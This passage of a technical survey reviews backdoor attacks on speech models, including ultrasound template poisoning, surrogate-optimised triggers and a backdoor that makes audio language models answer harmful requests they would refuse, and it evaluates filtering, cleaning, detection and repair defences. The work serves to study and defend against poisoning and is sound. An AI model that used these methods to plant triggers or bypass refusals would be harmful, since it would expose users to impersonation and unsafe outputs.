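After 20 passes of fine-tuning on clean images, the backdoor responded to images 81.0% of the time and to audio 99.2% of the time. Deleting 30% of the connector's weights or channels left success above 96%. Deleting 40% cut it to 4.0% for images and 15.0% for audio, but also made image descriptions somewhat worse. In Fortier and colleagues' speech system, a reused connector had little or no backdoor effect. They trained the encoder and language model anew on clean data, whereas Wang and colleagues left both as the attacker expected. Retraining the neighbouring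 parts might therefore damage the backdoor more than fine-tuning the connector alone.

### Shifting a stored voice template

A speaker recognition system can also accept an attacker without any change to its model. *Enrollment-stage Backdoor Attacks on Speaker Recognition Systems via Adversarial Ultrasound* by Li, Ze and colleagues (2023) describes Tuner, an attack that adds an inaudible sound while a person enrols. The stored template then matches both the person's voice and the added sound. The attacker can later get in by playing the sound alone, and the person can still log in as usual.

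Like the attack by Zheng and colleagues, Tuner relies on the microphone to convert ultrasound into lower frequencies. A microphone's output includes a small part proportional to the square of its input. If the attacker uses a sound $m(t)$ to vary the strength of an ultrasonic wave, squaring the result gives a low-frequency part of

$$\tfrac12 + m(t) + \tfrac12 m(t)^2.$$

The sound $m(t)$ reappears, together with the distortion $m(t)^2$. The distorted speech may still be intelligible, but a recognition model no longer matches it well to the speaker. When Li and colleagues played a victim's recorded voice through ultrasound, its average similarity to the real voice was only 0.240 to 0.323 across four models, too low for any of them to accept. Through an ordinary loudspeaker, the averages were 0.692 to 0.770. They therefore built the trigger from a few pure tones, because distorting these only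 adds a few more tones.

To see how one template can match two sounds, let $v$ be the embedding of the user's voice and $u$ that of the trigger, both of length one, with cosine similarity $\rho$. If the template lies exactly halfway between them, its similarity to each is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}.$$

Even if the two sounds have nothing in common ($\rho = 0$), this value is 0.71. Li and colleagues set the threshold for one model, ECAPA-TDNN, at 0.688 on LibriSpeech, so both sounds would just pass. This case is idealised because a person's voice varies between recordings and needs some margin. The trigger therefore has to resemble the victim's voice to some extent, and the attacker optimises it separately for each victim.

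One experiment suggests that tampering at enrolment matters, and that the trigger doesn't pass only because it resembles the victim. The system averages over the whole enrolment recording, so a 3.5-second trigger should affect a long recording less than a short one. The attack's success rate did fall as the victim spoke for longer, to 81% with six seconds of speech. A direct comparison with an untouched template would be stronger evidence.

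In digital tests on ECAPA-TDNN with twelve victims, the trigger passed verification 95.6% of the time on average, ranging from 87% to 100% across victims. The system still accepted the real users 90% to 100% of the time. To build a trigger, the attacker needs a few secret recordings of the victim and a copy of the target system that reports similarity scores. Li and colleagues also tried triggers built on ECAPA-TDNN against six other models, without querying those models. The triggers succeeded 97% to 99% of the time on four of them, 71% on SpeakerNet and 41% on WavLM-Xvec. But they varied the trigger's length from 1.5 to 4 seconds to suit the model, and an attacker who couldn't test the target would have to guess the right length.

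The attack also worked in real rooms, succeeding at least 91.7% of the time with the ultrasonic source a metre from the phone. Success rates varied by phone, averaging 96.7% on a Google Pixel and 87.8% on an OPPO Reno5, with lower rates on an iPhone X and a Samsung S6. Keyboard and mouse noise reduced both the attacker's success and the system's accuracy for real users. The victims' speech came from a loudspeaker in these tests, so the results don't show how well the attack would work on a person who moves or turns their head during enrolment.

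FenceSitter (Deng, Chen and Xu, 2022) shifts the template with specially designed background sound instead of ultrasound. It is meant to work whatever the user says and whenever they start speaking. Using background sound should remove the need for an ultrasonic loudspeaker, but the sound has to go unnoticed by somebody standing at the microphone.

Some researchers might not call either attack a backdoor, because the model's weights never change. A scan of the model would find nothing, and the trigger does not work against anyone else who enrols. On this view, the attacker has poisoned a stored record, as if by adding a second fingerprint to somebody's phone. Li and colleagues do call Tuner a backdoor, and the term fits if the template counts as part of the system. The complete verifier behaves normally for ordinary users and falsely accepts when the trigger appears, which meets both conditions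 of the formal definition.

### Access, persistence and reach

| Route | What the attacker needs | Effect of later training | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | Control of training, and a developer who adopts the model | Often weakens or removes the backdoor | Potentially all users, or one chosen speaker |
| Attached network | The ability to change the model's structure | Removed TrojanNet on images | Users of the altered model |
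| Aliasing backdoor | A public model's weights, but no training data | Survived on images; the speech test froze the encoder | Users of any model built on it |
| Reused encoder | Control of the encoder's original training | Transcription backdoor lost, emotion backdoor at 63.5% | Users of any system built on it |
| Poisoned connector | Copies of the matching encoder and language model | Survived 20 passes of connector fine-tuning | Users of systems with the same parts |
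| Enrolment | Recordings of the victim and a nearby ultrasonic source | Doesn't change the stored template | One person |

A poisoned model can reach far more people than an attack at enrolment, but only if developers adopt it. These success rates don't include the chance of adoption. A popular supplier could affect many products with one release, while an unknown uploader might wait a long time for an important company to use their encoder. Tuner avoids this problem because the attacker chooses the victim, but the attacker must be present when the victim enrols. Most people enrol only once on each device or service, so an attacker who misses that moment may wait years for another.

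The number of accounts at risk also depends on the payload. The artificial voice that Guo and colleagues used could match customers who enrolled long after the model was poisoned, and Fortier and colleagues planted up to 50 targets in one speaker identification model. An attacker using Tuner would have to attend 50 enrolments to reach that number.

Later training is a poor way to fix a poisoned template. A company can remove the old template by replacing its speaker model and asking everyone to enrol again. But if it recomputes templates from stored enrolment recordings instead, the victim's recording still contains the trigger, and the tests on other models suggest that the new template might match it too. The victim would need to record a new sample, preferably somewhere the attacker couldn't predict.

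## How much must the attacker know and control?

Researchers usually place attackers on one scale, from white-box (full knowledge of the target) through grey-box to black-box (none), but it makes little sense to rank attackers by access when they need different kinds. Tampering with a voice enrolment requires recordings of the victim but no change to the model, whereas a trojan attached to a speech recogniser changes the model without requiring recordings of anyone's voice.

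The scale works better for adversarial examples, where the attacker studies a model that already exists. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (2022) defines a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the model, including its architecture, parameters and gradients, and a black-box attacker as one who can access only its inputs and outputs. In the taxonomy by Kamel and colleagues, the black-box attacker sees only the system's decision to accept or reject. *SoK* (2020), a review of attacks on voice systems, defines a black-box attacker as one who knows only the task, and adds a "no-box" attacker who does not know even the task.

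These definitions don't suit an attacker who poisons training data. The victim may not have chosen an architecture when the attacker releases the recordings, in which case there is no model to inspect or query. The definitions also leave out the attacker's control over part of what the model will learn.

### Knowledge, control and access in use

An attacker may know any of the training data, the architecture, the weights or the target person's voice without knowing the others. Anyone who downloads a public speech model knows its architecture and weights but can't change the copies that other people use. Guo and colleagues' artificial voice can impersonate a customer without a recording of that customer, whereas Fortier and colleagues needed the victims' voices for their attack on verification.

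Attackers also differ in whether they control the recordings, the labels, the training process and the weights. A volunteer who contributes to a crowdsourced collection can supply altered recordings without knowing who will train on them, but may not control the labels. Koffas and colleagues give the example of Common Voice, Mozilla's public speech collection, in which volunteers check each recording against its transcript. A transcript changed to the payload would probably fail that check.

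Some attacks assume that the attacker can do nothing once the system is in use. *Ouroboros* (2026) attacks speech enhancement, the software that cleans up noisy speech in online meetings. It assumes that the attacker can't alter the audio, so the trigger has to occur without anyone adding it. The same assumption applies to speaker-activated backdoors. TrojanRoom requires somebody to enter the room and talk. *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026) lets the attacker play a sound while a person talks to a phone or a cash machine. The attacker doesn't know what the person will say and isn't allowed to drown out the speech with loud music.

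Lan and colleagues distinguish triggers that are the same for every recording from triggers that depend on the recording. They put raised pitch, guitar effects and converted voices in the second group, and object that the attacker must have the recording before transforming it. This requirement prevents an attacker from changing a command while somebody else is saying it. It matters less to an attacker who wants to give the command themselves, since they can prepare their own speech in advance and play it through a loudspeaker. The objection doesn't apply to TrojanRoom, where the room transforms live speech without any software.

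### The same access under different labels

Researchers use different labels for almost the same attacker. Xin and colleagues use "grey-box" for an attacker who controls a small number of training clips but doesn't know the model's architecture, parameters or training process. *Ouroboros* uses "black-box" for an attacker who can modify the training data but knows nothing about the model. *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound* calls its attacks "poison-only" instead.

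The two broadest lists of attacks, in the survey by Wen and colleagues and in *STEP* by Wang and colleagues, contradict each other. *STEP* calls attackers "grey-box" if they can only poison data and "white-box" if they also control training or the architecture. The table compares the labels from both lists with what eight attacks require. Neither list covers the last two attacks.

| Attack | Must know | Must be able to change | Must do in use | Label in Wen and colleagues | Label in Wang and colleagues |
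|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBSM and VSVC | Nothing about the model | Training clips, usually with labels | Play altered speech | Grey | Grey |
| JingleBack | Nothing about the model | Training clips, usually with labels | Play altered speech | White | Grey |
| TrojanRoom | The room's size and materials, and where the device stands | Training clips and labels | Speak in the room | White | Grey |
| FlowMur | The task, and the clips of one class | Clips of that class, not their labels | Play a sound during speech | Grey | Grey |
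| Position-independent trigger (Shi and colleagues) | The whole model | All the training data and the training process | Play a sound during speech | Grey | White |
| *TrojanModel* | The acoustic model | The acoustic model | Play a sound | Grey | White |
| *Hidden in the Noise* | The whole model, according to its threat model | Some training data, or the weights | Supply altered speech | – | – |
| Speaker-activated backdoor (Krčo and colleagues) | The target's voice | The fine-tuning process | Nothing | – | – |

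PBSM and JingleBack, in the first two rows, show the problem most clearly. Both attacks alter training clips and assume no knowledge of the model, yet Wen and colleagues label JingleBack white-box and PBSM grey-box. Koffas and colleagues, who introduced JingleBack, call it grey-box. Chen and colleagues likewise state that TrojanRoom's attacker can only poison data and doesn't know the preprocessing, architecture, parameters or training strategy.

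Wen and colleagues also understate what some attacks require. They label the attack by Shi and colleagues grey-box, but Chen and colleagues describe it as needing full knowledge of the architecture and complete control of training, and Lan and colleagues and Guo and colleagues give similar accounts. Wen and colleagues give the same label to *TrojanModel*, whose attacker modifies the recogniser itself. A reader who used their labels to judge which attacks an outsider could carry out would be wrong in all four of these cases. Wang and colleagues base their labels on what the attacker can change, so their labels fit the original threat models better.

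Wang and colleagues use "grey-box" for nearly opposite kinds of access in the same paper. A grey-box attacker has some of the training data but can't see inside the model, while a grey-box defender can see inside the model but doesn't have the training data.

*Hidden in the Noise*, Lin and colleagues' study of audio language models, is harder to classify. Its threat model, labelled white-box, gives the attacker full access to the target but no control over training details such as the model's structure and loss function. It also lets the attacker alter the parameters directly. Someone who can do that could presumably retrain a copy with any loss they liked, so the restriction means little. The white-box label describes what the attacker is allowed to know, but the attack itself doesn't need this access. It adds triggers to some of the training clips and replaces their answers, which Wang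 and colleagues would call grey-box.

*SpeechGuard* (2026), a defence paper, similarly assumes an attacker who poisons data but also knows the model's architecture and parameters and controls the training procedure. This is reasonable for a defence, since one that stops a powerful attacker should also stop a weaker one using the same methods. But it would be a poor basis for estimating how much access poisoning requires.

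Claims about who faces the strictest conditions don't help much, because each attacker is more restricted than the other in some respect. Chen and colleagues call TrojanRoom's conditions "the strictest setting in backdoor attacks", and Lan and colleagues say they know of no tighter restriction on knowledge than FlowMur's. TrojanRoom's attacker can change labels and alter any clip in the dataset, since the method also adds other rooms' echoes to the clips it doesn't poison. FlowMur's attacker has only one class of clips and doesn't change labels, but can play sounds from a loudspeaker, which TrojanRoom forbids.

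A list of what the attacker can do is more useful than a label for the attacker, because a developer can compare each item with their own supply chain. *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* (2026), for example, assumes an attacker who can add a synthetic sound to some training clips and change their emotion labels, but can't alter the architecture, the training algorithm or the way the model runs. At test time, the attacker can only add the same sound.

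### FlowMur: replacing the target with a stand-in

Lan and colleagues designed FlowMur to optimise a trigger, as Shi and colleagues did, but without control of the victim's model. The attacker has the training clips of the target word, such as "yes", and knows that the victim is building a command recogniser, but doesn't have the clips of other words or any details of the model.

The attacker fills these gaps with substitutes. They collect an auxiliary dataset of other spoken words, combine it with the target word's clips, and train a surrogate model on the result. They then search for a short sound $\delta$ that makes the surrogate hear the target word wherever the sound falls in a clip:

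$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{\tau} L\big(f_{\text{sur}}(\text{Add}(x,\delta,\tau)),\,y_t\big), \qquad |\delta[n]|\le\epsilon.$$

$f_{\text{sur}}$ is the surrogate, $y_t$ is the target word, $\text{Add}(x,\delta,\tau)$ places the sound $\delta$ at position $\tau$ in clip $x$, and $\epsilon$ limits the sound's amplitude. Each step picks a random position, measures how far the surrogate's output is from the target word, and adjusts the sound to reduce that error. Adding recorded background noise during the search makes the sound more robust in a real room.

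The attacker then adds the sound to clips of the target word and leaves the labels correct. A faint hiss is more noticeable in a quiet clip than in a loud one, so FlowMur scales the trigger to each clip by the factor

$$s = 10^{-\text{SNR}/20}\,\frac{\|x\|}{\|\delta\|},$$

where the speech is the signal and $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of a sound's total energy. At the default of 30 dB, the trigger has a thousandth of the speech's energy. The position is random again.

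Lan and colleagues compared FlowMur with the whistle trigger of Xin and colleagues, which also needs only the target word's clips. They tested it on ten English words from Speech Commands and eight Persian football terms, such as "red card".

| Trigger | English words | Persian football terms |
|---|---|---|
| Whistle, fixed position | 36.17% | 25.76% |
| Whistle, random position | 56.65% | 56.33% |
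| FlowMur | 99.83% | 98.29% |

Clean accuracy barely changed in any of these tests. FlowMur also succeeded 98.20% of the time on a model that identifies ten speakers and 89.05% of the time on longer commands such as "put on the music".

The gap of more than 40 points probably overstates the benefit of optimisation. Xin and colleagues' own clean-label experiment succeeded more than 90% of the time after they altered about half of the target word's clips, whereas Lan and colleagues altered 70% and succeeded 36.17% of the time. Trigger length may explain much of the difference, because Lan and colleagues' whistle lasted half as long as the clip, while Xin and colleagues normally used a trigger as long as the whole clip. When the trigger lasted only a tenth of a second, the whistle at random positions did better than FlowMur, because a short whistle is still distinctive while a short optimised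 sound has to work at many positions.

It is also hard to tell how much of FlowMur's success comes from the poisoned data. The attacker optimises the trigger sound against a surrogate model that has no backdoor, so the sound fools a clean model, much like an adversarial example, and might fool the victim's model without any poisoning. The published tables don't give the trigger's success rate on an unpoisoned model, which would settle the question.

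### When the surrogate is the wrong kind of model

Since the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture, Lan and colleagues tried every combination of four: two convolutional networks of different sizes, a ResNet and a recurrent network. These are the attack success rates for the Persian terms:

| Victim's model | Small convolutional surrogate | Large convolutional surrogate | ResNet surrogate | Recurrent surrogate |
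|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 99.10% | 99.95% | 98.10% | 86.71% |
| Large convolutional | 98.29% | 99.90% | 96.48% | 92.57% |
| ResNet | 98.24% | 97.29% | 98.90% | 91.71% |
| Recurrent | 78.33% | 92.57% | 86.10% | 91.43% |

The attack succeeded 97.3% of the time on average when the two architectures matched and 93.0% when they didn't. On the English words, the averages were 98.0% and 97.4%. (The paper's text gives 89.72% as the lowest English result, but the lowest in its table is 92.85%.) Knowing the architecture therefore raised the success rate by about four percentage points on one dataset and less than one on the other. The combinations with the lowest success rates all involved the recurrent network, which processes sound quite differently from the other three. None of the four was a transformer, so the results may not apply to many current speech models.

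The attacker didn't need much auxiliary data either. The attack succeeded 99.74% of the time when the attacker had five English words and the victim had 30, and 95.83% of the time when the attacker had four Persian terms and the victim had 14.

However, the auxiliary words always came from the same collection as the victim's. The clips had the same length and format, and many of the same people may have recorded both sets. A real attacker could copy the length and format from the target-word clips they already have, but might have to collect other speech from different people with different microphones. Lan and colleagues say the method works because models trained on similar data behave similarly. They varied how many words the attacker had, but not how closely the recordings resembled the victim's, so the attack remains mostly untested with less similar recordings.

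FlowMur also requires control over much of one class's training data. If the ten English words are equally common, 70% of the target word's training clips is about 1,600 recordings, or 7% of the whole training set. Lan and colleagues also report success above 80% at lower rates, down to 10% of the target word's clips, or about 230 recordings. When all of the target word's clips were poisoned, clean accuracy dropped sharply because the training set had no examples of the word without the trigger.

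An auditor might miss the trigger sound in the training data, but a person giving a command would probably hear it during an attack. In a listening test with 20 volunteers, 68% of answers rated the 30 dB clips clean, compared with 78.4% for untouched clips. In a laboratory test, six people spoke commands while a phone a metre away played the trigger at 55 dB, about the volume of ordinary conversation. The attack succeeded more than 79% of the time for every speaker. The average success rate fell to 57.96% at 45 dB and rose to 94.07% at 65 dB.

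### What more access buys

The most reliable comparisons test the same attack while varying only the attacker's access. In these, control of the training process made the largest difference. Zhao and colleagues tried to make an attacker's own voice match any customer. The attack usually worked when they could change the training loss and usually failed when they were limited to something close to ordinary poisoning. For triggers based on voices and emotions, Yao and colleagues cut the number of poisoned clips by more than half by controlling training.

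The benefit can also be small. When the trigger was hidden below a room's background noise, controlling training as well as data raised success against live speech by only several percentage points. An attacker who can already poison the data might not think that gain justifies infiltrating a training service. Controlling training may help the voice attack more because the model must learn that one person sounds like everybody, which ordinary training works against, while a fixed sound is easy to learn anyway.

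The main benefit of controlling the labels is that the attacker needs fewer poisoned clips. Koffas and colleagues found that stronger guitar effects raised JingleBack's success rate, most visibly when the attack was performing poorly, as it did with correct labels. An attacker who can't control the labels can therefore partly compensate with a more obvious trigger, though the clip is then more likely to attract attention.

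The available evidence doesn't show that more access lets an attacker use a quieter trigger. This is often assumed, because an attacker who tunes the model and the sound together should be able to use a fainter sound. Lan and colleagues describe the trigger of Shi and colleagues as audible, even though that attacker controls everything, while listeners in their own test rated FlowMur's clips clean in most of their answers. They didn't compare the two attacks side by side, so how much an attacker loses by using a surrogate instead of the real model is unknown. The tests with matching architectures don't measure this loss, because the surrogate still had different weights and training data.

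Some complex payloads may require the attacker to control training. Lan and colleagues limit FlowMur to systems that choose from a list of commands, and suggest that a backdoor in a full transcription system might need a changed architecture or loss function. Yet Bartolini and colleagues made Whisper write whole invented sentences with poisoned data alone. A payload that depends on the speaker's words seems harder. Krčo and colleagues used a preliminary training phase and extra weight on the changed words to make a recogniser insert or delete "not", and both techniques require control of training. This payload plausibly needs such control, but nobody seems to have tried it with poisoned data alone.

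For a developer, keeping the architecture secret would do little against an attack like FlowMur. Limiting each contributor's share of a label's recordings might do more. If no contributor could supply more than 1% of a word's clips, FlowMur's attacker would have about 23 recordings, a tenth of the smallest number that Lan and colleagues tested. The attacker could reach that minimum by opening ten accounts, so the limit would help only if the developer could tell that the accounts belonged to the same person.

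## Which triggers survive which defences?

Most researchers test a defence on one or two kinds of trigger, which makes their results hard to compare. *Hidden in the Noise* allows a fairer comparison because Lin and colleagues planted five triggers in the same three audio language models and applied the same two defences to all of them. Three triggers were acoustic (a changed speaking rate, background noise and a changed volume) and two were speaker-based (an emotional tone and an accent).

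The payload was an answer to a request that the model should refuse. Lin and colleagues built a set of 2,000 harmful requests on subjects such as fraud and hacking. They added the trigger to 5% of the training requests and replaced the refusals with compliant answers. They also included 1,000 ordinary helpful conversations to keep the models useful. Clean performance here means the share of untriggered harmful requests that the model refuses.

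Each cell below gives attack success rates, in per cent, for Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-O, in that order.

| Trigger | No defence | Voice activity detection | Mixing in clean weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking rate | 100 / 100 / 100 | 55.0 / 95.0 / 100 | 65.0 / 23.0 / 94.2 |
| Emotion | 100 / 100 / 100 | 35.0 / 97.9 / 96.0 | 0 / 4.8 / 0 |
| Noise | 82.0 / 98.0 / 86.0 | 3.0 / 0 / 1.0 | 0 / 0 / 92.8 |
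| Accent | 34.3 / 40.7 / 78.2 | 15.0 / 42.2 / 68.0 | 9.6 / 12.2 / 79.6 |
| Volume | 6.2 / 5.2 / 3.4 | 6.2 / 3.8 / 3.4 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

The models never learned the volume trigger, so its low success rates don't show whether the defences work. Many audio systems scale every clip to a similar level before processing it, which would erase a change in volume. The accent backdoor worked on this set of requests but barely carried over to another set, AdvBench. It succeeded 53.0% of the time there on average, but the models also failed to refuse 45.3% of the requests without the accent.

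Voice activity detection deletes only the parts of a clip without speech, so a speaking-rate trigger usually survives it. Qwen2-Audio was an exception, perhaps because it relied partly on pause length or total clip length, which the deletions change.

The noise backdoor's collapse is more surprising, because Lin and colleagues' formula adds the noise to the speech, and the detector should let through any chunk that contains both. The models probably relied on the noise in the gaps, where no speech covers it. If so, this defence would work less well against noise that plays only while somebody is talking, and Bartolini and colleagues did find triggers over background talk hard to remove from Whisper's input. The defence did little harm by the paper's own measure. Excluding the volume backdoors, the models still refused at least 93.2% of untriggered harmful requests.

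The other defence, Fine-Mixing, combines the backdoored model's weights with those of a clean version. It badly damaged Qwen2.5-Omni, which then refused only 0.1% to 22.0% of untriggered harmful requests, compared with 82.0% to 100% before. (The paper's text puts the figure below 15% for every attack, but its table gives 22.0% for the volume attack.) Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to hallucinations and irrelevant answers. A model that produces nonsense can't produce the payload either, so Qwen2.5-Omni's low attack success rates don't show that the mixing removed its backdoors.

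The other two models kept refusing at least 86.5% of the time. Mixing erased the emotion backdoor from both, but MiniCPM-O still responded to the noise trigger 92.8% of the time, slightly more often than before. It is unclear why mixing removed one backdoor but not the other.

### Filtering the training data

A developer who has the training data can try to remove the poisoned clips before training. The defence in *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands* (Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) looks for clips whose sound doesn't match their label. It first trains a network on the recordings without labels, so false labels can't affect what the network learns. It then sorts the clips into 1,000 clusters of similar sounds and discards every clip whose label differs from the most common one in its cluster. A second pass repeats the clustering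 after a projection that separates the remaining labels more clearly.

In their main test, the attacker added a quiet clap to about 5,400 clips of miscellaneous words and relabelled them "left".

| Defence | Poisoned clips removed | Clean clips removed | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 99.75% |
| Activation clustering | 4.23% | 24.39% | 99.26% |
| Spectral signatures | 70.27% | 43.29% | 99.51% |
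| Unsupervised clusters, one pass | 99.57% | 7.42% | 1.72% |
| Unsupervised clusters, two passes | 99.72% | 5.50% | 0.25% |

Activation clustering, which also failed on a speech language model, uses vectors from the poisoned model itself. Spectral signatures use such vectors too, scoring each clip by how far it lies along their main directions of variation. That method removed most of the poisoned clips but left about 1,600. Thebaud and colleagues found that a few dozen were enough for a strong backdoor, so a filter has to remove almost every poisoned clip. Their own method removed 97.56% of the poisoned clips when the trigger was a dog's bark, but the attack still succeeded 22.06% of the time.

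When the clap played at half its original volume rather than a tenth, the clustering method removed only 0.02% of the poisoned clips, and the attack succeeded 99.51% of the time. The loud claps probably made the poisoned clips so similar that they formed their own clusters, in which "left" was the most common label. A person who listened to a few "left" clips would notice such a clap at once, so listening and clustering complement each other.

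This filter should also miss clean-label poisoning, because a clean-label clip's label matches its audio. The adversarial-noise detector that Li Xinyuan and colleagues tried suits that attack better, at least when the poison includes an adversarial perturbation.

A developer can also search for a known trigger. *Mitigating Backdoor Triggered and Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks in Voice Authentication Systems* (Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter for PBSM, the attack that raises the pitch of speech and adds a short high tone. Each account had ten three-second clips. In 5% of the accounts, every clip contained the trigger, and in another 5%, an attacker's voice replaced half the clips.

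The filter measures the energy around the tone's expected frequencies, the average pitch, the energy above 4 kHz, and how much the pitch and high-frequency energy vary. It combines the last four measurements into a weighted score for each clip. It then labels the whole account as triggered, legitimate or uncertain, and a neural network checks the accounts again.

Mohammadi and colleagues report that the filter missed no triggered accounts. On VoxCeleb, it wrongly flagged 28 legitimate accounts and set aside 59 more for manual review. On LibriSpeech, it wrongly flagged 30 and set aside 112 more. After the neural network's check, they report attack success rates of 4.17% on LibriSpeech, 11.11% on VoxCeleb and 15.22% on the two combined. If 5% of the test accounts were triggered, the first two rates correspond to about one account each, so the difference between them means little.

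Mohammadi and colleagues compare these rates with 95% to 100% before the defence, a range taken from Cai and colleagues' attacks on keyword spotters. They didn't measure the attack on an undefended version of their own system, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The filter also has the advantage of being designed for a known kind of trigger. It might flag people with unusually high voices, and none of its measurements target speaking rate, room echoes or phase.

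### Cleaning the incoming audio

Cleaning changes the audio just before it reaches the model, so it needs no access to the training data. It works best when the trigger occupies a part of the recording that the model does not need. Xiong and colleagues tested four cleaning methods against GDBack, whose trigger delays some frequencies more than others but hardly changes their strength.

| Cleaning | ECAPA-TDNN: clean accuracy | ECAPA-TDNN: attack success | RawNet3: clean accuracy | RawNet3: attack success |
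|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.89% | 99.70% | 99.33% | 94.89% |
| Resample to 8 kHz | 10.32% | 91.81% | 55.60% | 96.72% |
| Remove sound above 3.4 kHz | 13.59% | 98.92% | 94.13% | 98.21% |
| Random phase changes | 98.85% | 99.66% | 99.22% | 94.85% |
| Random all-pass filter | 98.92% | 99.66% | 98.31% | 93.40% |

None of these defences stopped the attack without unacceptable side effects. The random changes to phase or delay were presumably too weak to disguise the trigger, and stronger ones might work better. The trigger's delay peaks at about 12 milliseconds at 4,000 Hz but is still about 2 milliseconds at 3,400 Hz, so part of the trigger gets past the low-pass filter. This would explain RawNet3's results.

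ECAPA-TDNN's results with the low-pass filter are harder to interpret. Its accuracy on ordinary speech was 13.59%, so it may have classified nearly every filtered clip as the target speaker, with or without the trigger. Xiong and colleagues don't report how often it did so without the trigger, so false activations could account for most of the 98.92% attack success rate.

*SpeechGuard* cleans only the clips that a detector has already flagged. It divides the spectrogram into small cells, each covering a short time and a narrow band of frequencies, and a neural network decides which cells to keep. During training, the correct answer for each cell is to keep it if the speech has more energy than the trigger and delete it otherwise. The tests covered random noise, an everyday sound such as a whistle, and a 6 kHz tone. (The paper calls the tone ultrasonic and inaudible, but most people can hear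 6 kHz.)

The cleaning cut attack success from at least 97.95% to between 0.35% and 9.38%. On spoken commands, the models then recognised the right word in 94% to 95% of clips that had contained the tone, 86% to 87% of those with the everyday sound and 61% of those with random noise. The tone occupies few spectrogram cells, so deleting them leaves most of the speech, whereas random noise covers the whole spectrogram. The method seems unsuited to transformations such as raised pitch, which have no cells of their own to delete.

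The training procedure needs about 100 triggered clips, which the detector can supply, but it also needs clean speech to compare them with. In a deployed system, nobody has a clean copy of an attacker's recording. The paper typically uses clean clips with the same label, so somebody has to work out what the speaker really says in each triggered clip.

### Detecting triggered inputs

*SpeechGuard*'s detector adapts STRIP, which mixes other sounds into a clip and checks whether the model's answers stay unusually constant. The adapted version sets the volume of the added sound relative to the clip's. If the defender accepts false alarms on 5% of clean clips, the detector misses at most 10% of triggered ones.

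A test that mixes in other speech and checks whether the answers vary can miss a trigger that is easy to disrupt, because the mixing may switch off the backdoor and make the answers vary as usual. In *STEP*, Wang and colleagues therefore look for two signs of a backdoor: a label that stays the same when it should change, and one that changes when it should stay the same. Their detector needs only the model's final label, not its probabilities or weights.

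To look for unusual stability, STEP mixes the test clip $x$ with a random clean utterance:

$$\tilde{x} = \alpha x + (1-\alpha)\,x_{\text{rand}}.$$

It uses three values of $\alpha$, with five random utterances for each, and records how often the label changes. It also tests for unusual fragility by applying 11 mild distortions, including noise, room echoes, resampling, low-pass filtering and speed changes. These shouldn't alter who is speaking or what they say, so a label that often changes is suspicious.

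STEP learns the normal pattern of changes from clean clips alone, with one anomaly detector for mixing and another for distortion. If $s_B$ and $s_P$ are the two anomaly scores, on a scale from zero to one, the final score is

$$s = (1-\beta)\,s_P + \beta\,s_B, \qquad \beta = \frac{1/\sigma_B^2}{1/\sigma_P^2 + 1/\sigma_B^2},$$

where $\sigma_B^2$ and $\sigma_P^2$ are the variances of the scores on clean speech. The score that varies less on clean speech therefore gets more weight. The whole test takes 26 queries in addition to the original one.

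Wang and colleagues tested seven attacks on a network that identifies 251 speakers. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that a random triggered clip gets a higher anomaly score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. The equal error rate here is the error rate at the threshold where the share of triggered clips missed equals the share of clean clips flagged.

| Trigger | STRIP, AUROC | STEP, AUROC | STEP, equal error rate |
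|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tone | 99.97% | 99.97% | 0.51% |
| Everyday sound | 100.00% | 99.85% | 0.31% |
| "Ultrasonic" tone | 99.97% | 100.00% | 0.06% |
| PBSM | 91.61% | 97.34% | 8.47% |
| JingleBack | 88.42% | 94.96% | 8.13% |
| Room echoes | 76.23% | 95.67% | 7.53% |
| Emotion | 76.56% | 97.65% | 6.78% |
| Average | 90.39% | 97.92% | 4.54% |

The two kinds of test complement each other. Mixing alone scored 99.84% on the fixed tone but only 56.61% on emotion and 58.13% on room echoes, little better than guessing. Distortion alone scored 94.37% on emotion and 94.04% on room echoes, but 89.52% on the tone.

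Three other detectors did badly. SCALE-UP, which changes the volume, averaged 50.01%, because the speaker model scales every clip to the same level. NEO, which replaces short stretches of audio with noise, averaged 49.56%, because many of these triggers affect the whole clip. TeCo, which also applies distortions, averaged 22.82%, because it usually gave clean clips higher suspicion scores than triggered ones. Reversing its scores would help with most of the attacks but not with the high tone, on which it reached 85.36%.

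On other systems, STEP averaged 98.32% for ECAPA-TDNN, 97.5% for a command recogniser with the original architecture, and 92.6% and 91.5% for two with different architectures. Against the speaker verification attack by Zhai and colleagues, which uses a different tone for each cluster of voices, it scored 99.8%. Wang and colleagues also made 180 recordings by playing triggered clips through a loudspeaker to three phones. STEP detected every one that activated the backdoor, but Wang and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate for clean speech in the same room.

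The attacks in the main tests may have been easier to detect than most real ones. Wang and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training data, several times the rate in many published attacks, and a trigger that the model learned less strongly might behave differently. They also describe JingleBack as using a music jingle, but the original attack by Koffas and colleagues used guitar effects, so the two versions may differ. An attacker who knew about STEP could try to design a trigger that passes both of its tests. Wang and colleagues argue that this would be difficult, because a trigger strong enough to survive distortion would tend to survive mixing too, but they didn't test it.

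False alarms are a bigger obstacle in daily use. In the hypothetical household service, a defence with an error rate of 4.54% would flag about 4,500 legitimate requests a day to catch nine or ten deliberate attacks. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more attacks. The company could instead check only the requests that the model labels "unlock", about 1,000 a day, and ask the user to confirm the suspicious ones. This would also avoid most of the extra queries.

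### Repairing the model

A defender who has the model's weights and some clean speech can try to remove the backdoor itself. Zhou, Lin and Liu (2025), in *Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition*, deleted neurons one at a time to find those that the backdoor depended on. These neurons tended to have larger gradients on clean speech than neurons that served only ordinary recognition. Their repair method therefore fine-tunes the model with a penalty on large gradients:

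$$L = L_{\text{ce}} + \lambda\,\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{ce}}\|_2,$$

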